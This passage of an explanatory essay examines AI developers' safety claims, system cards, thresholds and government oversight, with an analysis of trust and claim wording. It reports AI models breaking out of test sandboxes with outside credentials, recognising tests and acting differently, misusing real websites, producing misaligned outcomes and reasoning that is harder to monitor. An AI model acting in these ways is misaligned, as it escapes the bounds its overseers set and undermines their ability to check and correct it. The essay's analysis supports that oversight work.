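# Safety Claims by AI Developers and Government Scrutiny: How the Claims Are Made, Tested and Enforced

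## What developers claim about safety, and who checks

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI company about the risk of one of its models, the measures that lower that risk, or how carefully the company handles it. Companies make such claims about almost every major model, and customers, investors and governments act on them. The company making the claim has usually also designed the tests, run them and chosen which results to publish.

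### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Most of their models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can write prose and code, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software. Pre-training, the long and costly first stage of training, gives a model its general abilities, and later stages shape how it behaves. Staff often work with a model for some time before its release, when the developer opens it to outsiders through an app or an interface for programmers.

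A developer can release one model in more than one form. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser limits on cybersecurity and biology.

Limits like these are safeguards, which are measures that lower risk. Other examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. When a request is blocked, Anthropic answers with an older model instead, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's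 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and risk judgments. The tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do or how it behaves. Cards include some unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison, which tested agent work without the extra safeguards that customers get. Cards also vary greatly in length. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages for Opus 4.5, and complained that both companies described tests without giving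 the results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The card is based on the developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require specified stronger safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compared three frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them include conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short.

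### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims can concern a model's ability, its behaviour, its safeguards, the developer's conduct, or the future. Different evidence would refute each kind of claim, and outsiders are more likely to see some of that evidence than the rest.

Claims about ability place a model below some level of danger. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 has reached the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. One test, or one real case, in which Opus 5.5 did the work of such an expert would disprove the claim. Poor results are weaker evidence for the claim, because the testers' efforts to bring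 out the model's abilities, known as elicitation, may have missed some. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and based its judgment on Opus 5.5 partly on the modest differences between the two models, so if the first judgment was wrong, the second probably is too.

Developers usually describe a model's behaviour by comparing it with its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of bounds far less often than Mythos 5.1. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, is too close to Mythos 5.2 to rank the two, because the difference is only about four scenarios if each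 model faced the whole set.

It would count against the claim if someone else repeated the test and found a much higher rate, or if logs of real use showed the model doing what it had avoided in the sandbox. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a known difficulty because it can change how the model behaves. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

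Developers may rate a newer model as riskier than earlier ones. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk the company had also rated as very low. By 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

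One kind of safety claim is that a model's safeguards hold. Anthropic says that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. To refute the claim that these safeguards hold, someone would need a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging requests that reliably gets forbidden help from the model. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but how much this shows depends on how well it searched. The company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. These statements can both be true if the classifiers now stop fewer harmless requests. But blocks could also fall because the classifiers let more dangerous requests through, and only attacks on the safeguards can distinguish between these explanations.

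Some safety claims are about the company's own conduct, such as that it tests models before release or will pause if it must. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported one such claim from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Computing records or staff testimony could disprove this by showing that training began earlier. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety. It does not show what the company would do if a test result obliged it to stop, and a promise to pause is very hard to break if it does not say what would trigger the pause.

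Developers' claims about the future are promises that things will turn out well. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary in training and release to be confident that the systems would stay safe and under human control, and said the company would not yield to commercial pressure or politics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was vaguer in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, asking people to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming, to think about the effects on society, and to "get that right". No evidence available today could refute statements like these, but outsiders can look for the nearer consequences they should have. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) listed longer evaluations, restricted capabilities and later releases among the consequences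 of Amodei's promise. If none of these ever appears, the promise is probably empty.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

The developer holds the model, the training data and the test logs. Once a model is public, anyone can attack its safeguards or repeat some of the behavioural tests, and many people do. They cannot test versions that the company keeps to itself, which may be more capable. The developer also decides how much detail to publish, and sometimes has good reason to withhold it. When Anthropic described cases in which Claude had misused real websites, it left out the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers still have to take the company's word that the impact was minimal.

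Developers also control the thresholds their models are judged against. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argued that Anthropic's rewrite of the CB-2 threshold, which the company called a clarification, made the threshold harder to reach. Opus 4.8 fell short of the new version, which left open whether it had reached the old one.

A dispute over Mythos 5.2 illustrates how much outside scrutiny depends on access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepted Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons but rejected its decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for AI speeding up the company's own research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3. The estimate does not settle the matter because it referred to a different internal model, though he considered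 that model reasonably close in capability. He could make the objection only because METR had access to measure the effect inside the company. On biology, he still could not tell what score would have changed Anthropic's judgment.

The developer also lacks some of the information that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent.

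Developers have a financial interest in their own tests coming out well, because they earn money from a model after its release. Warnings can also benefit them financially. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, experts and former government evaluators said that the two companies' talk of danger seemed aimed at winning public favour and setting the terms of their own safety rules, at a time when both needed capital before going public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. These incentives do not make a given claim false, but a company's sincerity, whether it is reassuring or warning, is poor evidence about its model.

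### The checkers

Several public and private bodies try to close the gap:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily; it dates from 2023, under President Biden.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.
- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
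- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue companies that mislead consumers.
- Legislatures call executives to hearings and write the laws that the other public bodies apply.
- Private evaluators test models by agreement with the developer; METR and Frontier Design, along with UK AISI, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Much of the testing before release depends on the developer's consent. The Trump administration reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release under a voluntary framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days. Axios reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot know what a model must do to pass. Altman called the process productive and said that of course OpenAI had taken part.

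### How promises became checkable

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee (US Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences, a set of safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. Under this scheme, officials could have tested developers' safety claims and rejected them, but Congress did not adopt it. Altman told Axios in 2026 that he had expected lawmakers to set up a "basic framework". He blamed their failure on the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation.

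Written promises came first, on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is an archive copy of the announcement. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight items. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations and limitations, which meant outsiders could at least check whether a report existed.

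The commitments on particular models, however, covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could release a model as powerful as GPT-4 without having to report on it. Companies were to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as they responsibly could, and they decided how far that was. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out at the time that no one could enforce any of the commitments.

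The British government told Parliament that it had welcomed commitments from companies at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, to let its new institute test frontier models before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet allowed it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

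The next round of promises was more exact. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and state what the company would do if it reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

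Anyone can hold a company to a published threshold, which was impossible with a general assurance of care. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, under which it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But a company had only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in that assessment. The signatories could also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they could revise their approach if they gave reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

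## Altman's argument that safety claims must be confident

The Seoul commitments called for companies to publish thresholds but did not specify how sure a company must be before telling the public that a model is safe. Sam Altman's remarks on trust suggest that a developer must be confident a model is safe before calling it safe, or the public will stop believing the developer. None of the remarks quoted here contains this whole argument, which is reconstructed from his posts and interviews between August and November 2026. One of its premises has to come from research on trust instead.

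### What Altman has said about trust

Altman came closest to this argument in a post on X on 14 September, where he treated confidence as something the public should have and companies must supply. He wrote that "the world deserves confidence" that American AI companies will act responsibly, as quoted in BusinessToday's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that he also said every frontier lab has a responsibility to demonstrate that it can develop more capable systems safely. The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* also quoted him as saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin "providing this confidence".

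Altman has also discussed why the public lacks confidence in AI. In an August podcast, he conceded that the industry had explained the benefits of AI badly and called some scepticism of rapid change a good feature of society, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). In NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, he said that American scepticism of the technology industry's power was probably healthy in some ways but had gone "a little far".

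In early October Altman told Politico that people now expect assurances from the industry, according to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Потеря контроля* (2026). In Politico's own article on the conversation, also translated in ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he criticised AI companies for spending heavily on election campaigns. He doubted the money would improve anyone's opinion of AI and said the industry had to solve the problems that really worry people. He does not seem to think better publicity would be enough.

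### The premises

The reconstructed argument has four premises:

1. The public cannot check most safety claims for itself.
2. A false assurance costs a developer more trust than a true one earns.
3. One developer's failure damages trust in the others.
4. Government scrutiny makes a failure more likely to come to light.

If all four are true, a developer that wants to keep the public's trust should call a model safe only when it is confident that the model is safe.

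Altman's own remarks support the first premise. At a New York Times conference on 18 November, an interviewer asked him whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe. He answered "I don't know", and said he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, TheWrap reported. He complained that AI companies have too little insight into one another's practices. If the head of OpenAI cannot judge whether his closest competitor's approach is safe, customers and voters are unlikely to be able to.

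Altman's remarks omit the second premise. He says the industry needs trust, but he doesn't compare how much trust a true assurance gains with how much a false one loses. The argument needs that comparison, because if the two amounts were equal, a company that was right slightly more often than wrong would gain trust overall by reassuring everyone about everything.

Events in September gave some support to the third premise. A researcher left Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade, and the attention soon spread to the whole industry, according to MyJoyOnline. Altman then responded for the industry as well as his own company. The researcher's statement was a warning, not a failed safety claim, so the episode shows only that the public does not fully separate the companies' reputations.

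The fourth premise is plausible because more officials are now examining AI developers. After the Trump administration's review of GPT-6 Astra, Altman told Axios that working closely with the American, British and other safety institutes would matter more as models improved. Two days before the November conference, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegation. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which a journalist cannot do.

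A simple model shows how the second and fourth premises work together. Let p be the probability that a claim is true and q the probability that a false claim comes to light. The company gains G in trust if nobody shows the claim to be false, and loses L if somebody does. On average, making the claim raises trust when

p > 1 − G / (q(G + L)).

Suppose the loss is nine times the gain. If every false claim comes to light, the company should make a claim only when it is more than 90% sure. If half of them do, the threshold drops to 80%. If only one in ten does, the threshold drops to zero, and a company that cares only about its reputation can gain by making claims with almost no evidence. The argument therefore depends on scrutiny. Without it, fear of losing trust gives a developer little reason to be careful, though the harm a false claim might do is still a reason.

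### Confidence from evidence and confidence of tone

A "confident" safety claim could be one backed by evidence good enough to justify near-certainty, however it is worded, or one that simply sounds certain. Altman's premises support a demand only for the first kind. If a false assurance is so damaging, the developer needs to be right, and sounding certain doesn't make its claim more likely to be true.

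A confident tone is also very weak evidence that a model is safe. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and an executive would sound confident about 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. Hearing the executive sound confident should raise the listener's estimate from 80% to about 81%. If the model instead passed a test that 95% of safe models and only 20% of unsafe ones pass, the estimate should rise from 80% to 95%. The first case describes any company that would reassure the public whether or not its model was safe.

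Over eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, Altman expressed both caution and confidence about AI safety. On 2 September he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). He called for caution but said that things had gone quite well so far. Thirteen days later, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he said he was "very confident" in the ability of his company and the industry to develop AI safely. *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, interprets this as developing AI without significant harm to the general public.

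Altman's interview with Fortune, recorded on 11 September, suggests that he had not learned anything reassuring in between. "We have not solved alignment", he said, meaning that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably act as people intend. He believed that no lab had solved it, and rumours that labs thought they had solved it sufficiently made him nervous, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Here he is worried about confidence without enough evidence.

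The remarks of 2 and 15 September can still be reconciled. At Dreamforce, Altman said that the companies would keep safety "way ahead of capabilities" and would "slow down or stop" if they could not. On this reading, he was confident that the companies would stop in time, even if he was unsure what lay ahead, and he made no promise about any particular model. There is some evidence for this in OpenAI's case. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, and that Altman says it should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

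But the Dreamforce remark covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, and in November Altman did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He probably did not know in September either. He might reply that he had spoken of the industry's *ability* to develop AI safely, and that a company can have an ability without using it. That fits his wording, but listeners deciding whether to trust the industry want to know what it will do. At least for the companies he does not run, he seems to have had little basis for his confidence.

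As part of his argument, Altman said the world should trust the companies to do the right thing "because it's the right thing and we feel the magnitude ...". Outsiders cannot observe how strongly an executive feels this, and an executive who feels it deeply can still misjudge a model.

Evidence often supports a more qualified claim. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported OpenAI's finding that, in one internal test of how models use a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Someone who hears only the first result will probably be too reassured, because the second makes it harder for OpenAI to notice if Astra misbehaves.

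### How often a careful developer will be wrong

Even good evidence leaves some chance of error, and the chance grows with the number of claims. If each claim is right with probability p, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them are right is p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − pⁿ.

For 20 claims, this is 64% when p is 0.95 and 18% when p is 0.99. A developer that releases several models a year and makes several claims about each will reach 20 claims quickly.

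| Chance that each claim is right | At least one failure in 5 claims | In 20 claims | In 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | under 1% | 2% | 10% |

A developer that is 95% sure of each safety claim it makes is more likely than not to have made a false one by its fourteenth. To keep the chance that any of 20 claims is false below 5%, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each. Few tests of AI models can support that much confidence, particularly when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

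The third premise, that one company's failure damages all of them, raises the risk further because the relevant n becomes the number of claims the whole industry makes. If five developers each make 20 claims, and every claim is 95% reliable, the chance of at least one failure is 99.4%. If one developer improves to 99% and the others stay at 95%, it greatly reduces its own risk, but the industry's falls only to 98.6%. A company that cares about the industry's reputation therefore cannot protect it alone, which gives Altman a good reason to want the shared safety standards he keeps calling for.

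The chance of a public failure also depends on scrutiny. If a developer makes 20 claims that are each 95% reliable, that chance is about 64% when every false claim comes to light, but about 40% when only half do. A developer could therefore look more reliable than it is for a long time, and then seem to get worse when governments begin to check.

Real claims are not independent. Anthropic's judgments on the biological risk of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for example, are linked. Such links usually make it less likely that any claim is false, but more likely that several are false at once. In the extreme case, 20 claims held at 95% confidence are either all true or all false, so there is only a 5% chance of any error, but an error means all 20 are wrong. The average number of false claims is one whether the claims are fully linked or independent. It is unknown whether the public would forgive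 20 related errors more easily than 20 separate ones.

Even a careful company that makes many claims should therefore expect to be publicly wrong eventually. If a single false assurance destroyed trust, no frontier developer could stay trusted for long. A developer can protect itself somewhat by saying how sure it is. If it describes 20 claims as 95% certain, it has told readers to expect about one error, a defence it would not have if it had called them all certain.

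### What research says about trust

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), by the American psychologist Paul Slovic. It describes a study in which 103 college students read 45 hypothetical news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The bad news affected trust much more than the good news. Slovic suggested that this was partly because bad events tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening, and partly because people find sources of bad news more credible.

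The same is true of AI safety, where a break-in by a model is news but a day without a disaster is not. But Slovic's participants were students reacting to invented reports about a different technology, and what people say about their trust may differ from what they do. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed people in Britain about genetically modified food. They again found that bad news had more effect overall, but also that people's existing views influenced how they took the news. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may dismiss a reassuring test result and treat a failure as confirmation, and a supporter may do the opposite.

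People's initial level of trust therefore matters, and for AI companies it is low. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, found that 59% of the adults and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In May 2025, Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Their question covered any business that uses AI, so the rise may have little to do with frontier developers. Pew did its fieldwork in 2024, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show how much trust those failures destroyed. But most Americans already had little confidence in AI companies, which makes "collapse" an odd word for what the companies risk.

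*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and a colleague, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, people saw figures on matters such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The result may not fully apply to a company describing its own product, which has more at stake than a statistics office, but it is evidence against the idea that any admission of doubt would destroy trust in a developer.

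Research on witnesses bears more directly on the two kinds of confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun, Barbara Spellman and a colleague had people judge testimony from witnesses who were more or less sure of what they said. People found confident witnesses more believable at first. But an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible. If people judge companies the same way, a confident tone helps a developer until its first public error, which the calculation above suggests will come, and hurts it afterwards.

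Altman's argument treats a loss of trust as the thing to avoid, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to that aim. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, she argued that people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust others, rather than simply trust more. To do this, they need information they can assess. On her view, if a developer has made careless claims, the public is right to stop believing it, and the loss of trust is a sign that people are judging well.

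### Objections

Demanding confidence may make companies less candid about safety. If the public punishes doubt, a developer with middling evidence can either overstate it or keep quiet, and both leave people knowing less. A strict rule of sounding confident would also discourage statements like Altman's own that alignment remains unsolved.

One reply is to make confidence a condition of releasing a model. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at Dreamforce that an AI leader who lacks confidence in a product should choose not to release it. Under that rule, a developer can admit that it is unsure as long as it holds the model back. The rule does more to address silence about doubts than overclaiming, because the developer still judges its own confidence and earns money if it decides that it is confident. Huang also said that no new laws were needed, so his version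 provides for no one else to challenge the developer's judgment.

A developer can also respond by claiming less. Altman refused to promise a world without harm in an interview with Politico. He said that people should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI, but that he would not accept really catastrophic risk, such as a serious loss of control, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. A company can defend a narrow promise about catastrophe more easily than a broad one about safety. However, Altman's audience at Dreamforce three weeks earlier had heard the broad promise, and few of them will have looked for the qualification.

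AI companies may also have a financial interest in how people see AI's risks. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many in the industry sincerely hold their views on AI safety, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A Mozilla report estimated that models anyone can download were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Strict safety rules might protect the larger companies from those rivals, so warnings can be good for business, as can assurances. Within four days, Altman told the same Axios reporter that coming models would be sobering for everybody and that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that OpenAI needs people to believe both claims.

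Altman says he would act against OpenAI's financial interest if safety required it. He told Fortune that he would be happy to stand up in front of investors and apologise. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), he also called a stock market flotation "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. NDTV noted that he owns no equity in OpenAI. The delay is better evidence than the promise because it postpones a chance to raise money, though a company may have several reasons to wait. His lack of equity removes one motive but leaves others, such as power and reputation.

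Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, went further and argued that commercial interest favours safety. He wrote that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. His argument would be more convincing if liability law were settled. Altman told Politico that a new system of responsibility was needed for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks on their own, which suggests he thinks the present one is inadequate.

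A financial motive matters because it makes a company more likely to offer the same reassurance about an unsafe model as about a safe one. If a company would do that, listeners can't use its confident tone to judge whether a model is safe.

The remaining objection is that OpenAI should not decide which risks the world accepts, even if its assurances are well founded, because people may be owed control over those decisions. Altman is partly sympathetic. In August he said that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In November he opposed any gradual handover of control to AI and said that people should keep the ability to make decisions, according to BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

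But people can keep control over AI and still have almost no control over the companies that build it. When Politico suggested to Altman that a president and a handful of executives were making AI safety policy behind closed doors, he said that he shared the concern and that OpenAI would make its products safe whatever the rules were. That may be sincere, but it still leaves the decision with OpenAI. Patrick Hillman, an executive at the AI company Logical Intelligence, asked for a firmer commitment from companies that call their own work dangerous: "show us what you are prepared to stop doing".

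Most people cannot evaluate a frontier model and do not want to, so they would have to rely on somebody's assurance even if they had a vote on every release. But that assurance could come from someone other than the seller. In Slovic's study, the only good news that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe. Pew found a similar wish for control, with 55% of American adults wanting more say over how AI is used in their own lives. The licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would have had a power much like the board's, because it could have revoked a developer's licence however confident the developer was.

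## Wording a claim so that it can be checked

A developer's safety claim can be disproved only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "This model is safe" is too vague. If someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer can reply that it meant a different version, that it meant only ordinary users, or that "safe" never meant free of all risk. To rule out such replies, a claim has to state the model version, the use, the threat, the threshold, the safeguards assumed, the period covered and the residual risk accepted.

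### One claim, rewritten

Suppose an invented developer is about to release Model X and wants to tell customers that it is safe.

A safety claim should begin with the version of the model, because a result for one form of a model may not apply to another. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra's skill at developing attacks came from a special access level for defensive work, not from the default product, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A developer would therefore write, "Model X 2.1, as we sell it to the public, is safe."

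The claim also needs to specify which use of the model it covers. A claim about what happens "when customers run it through our app or programming interface" does not cover use by the developer's own staff, who may have had the model for months with fewer restrictions.

The developer has to define the threat by specifying who might do what. For Astra, OpenAI considered both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own, and a safeguard against one may not work against the other. If the developer picks malicious users and writes that Model X "will not help customers attack computer systems", the claim is specific enough to be proved false, but it almost certainly is false, since any model that writes code can help some attacker a little. The developer needs a threshold, such as "will not let customers build working attacks on well-defended systems through previously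 unknown flaws".

A claim also has to name the safeguards it relies on. Otherwise, a tester who switches them all off and then obtains an attack will seem to have refuted it. The period it covers matters because attackers learn. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a claim based on tests in March needs an expiry date.

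Residual risk is the part that developers most often leave vague. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It puts no number on "sufficiently", and a cyberattack that cost ten billion dollars would fall outside the promise altogether. The invented developer can do better:

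> Customers who use Model X 2.1 through our app or programming interface cannot use it to build working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, as long as our refusal training, request screening and account monitoring are in place. We finished testing on 1 March and will renew or withdraw this claim by 1 September. We expect the model to give skilled users some help with attacks on poorly defended systems. We estimate a less than 1% chance that this help causes more than $1 billion of damage in those six months.

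One working attack by an ordinary customer on a well-defended system would refute the first sentence. Checking the 1% estimate would take a record of many such estimates, because one unlikely event would not refute it. Outsiders could score that record if a developer published an estimate for every model. The rewritten claim also covers much less than the original, and could be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

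### Where the thresholds lie

"Well-defended" is still loose, and real safety frameworks have the same problem. OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. High requires safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical also requires safeguards during development.

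OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also found the High threshold vague and warned that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High differently, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that greatly helped skilled hackers without automating anything could count as High under that description but not under the framework's.

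Anthropic's labels CB-1 and CB-2 correspond to two thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. CB-1 concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and its key words are "significantly help". The key words for CB-2 are "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

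This detail helps anyone who wants to dispute Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. They would have to show that such a team could get from design to dissemination with the model in place of the specialist. Running that experiment in full would be irresponsible, so the evidence has to be indirect. A dispute about CB-1 would more likely stall over what "significantly" means.

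OpenAI and Anthropic both measure the help a model gives against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023. Otherwise a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, find a small difference every time, and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI uses "critical" differently, for the higher of its two tiers. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to get a warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

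### Three ways to report a result

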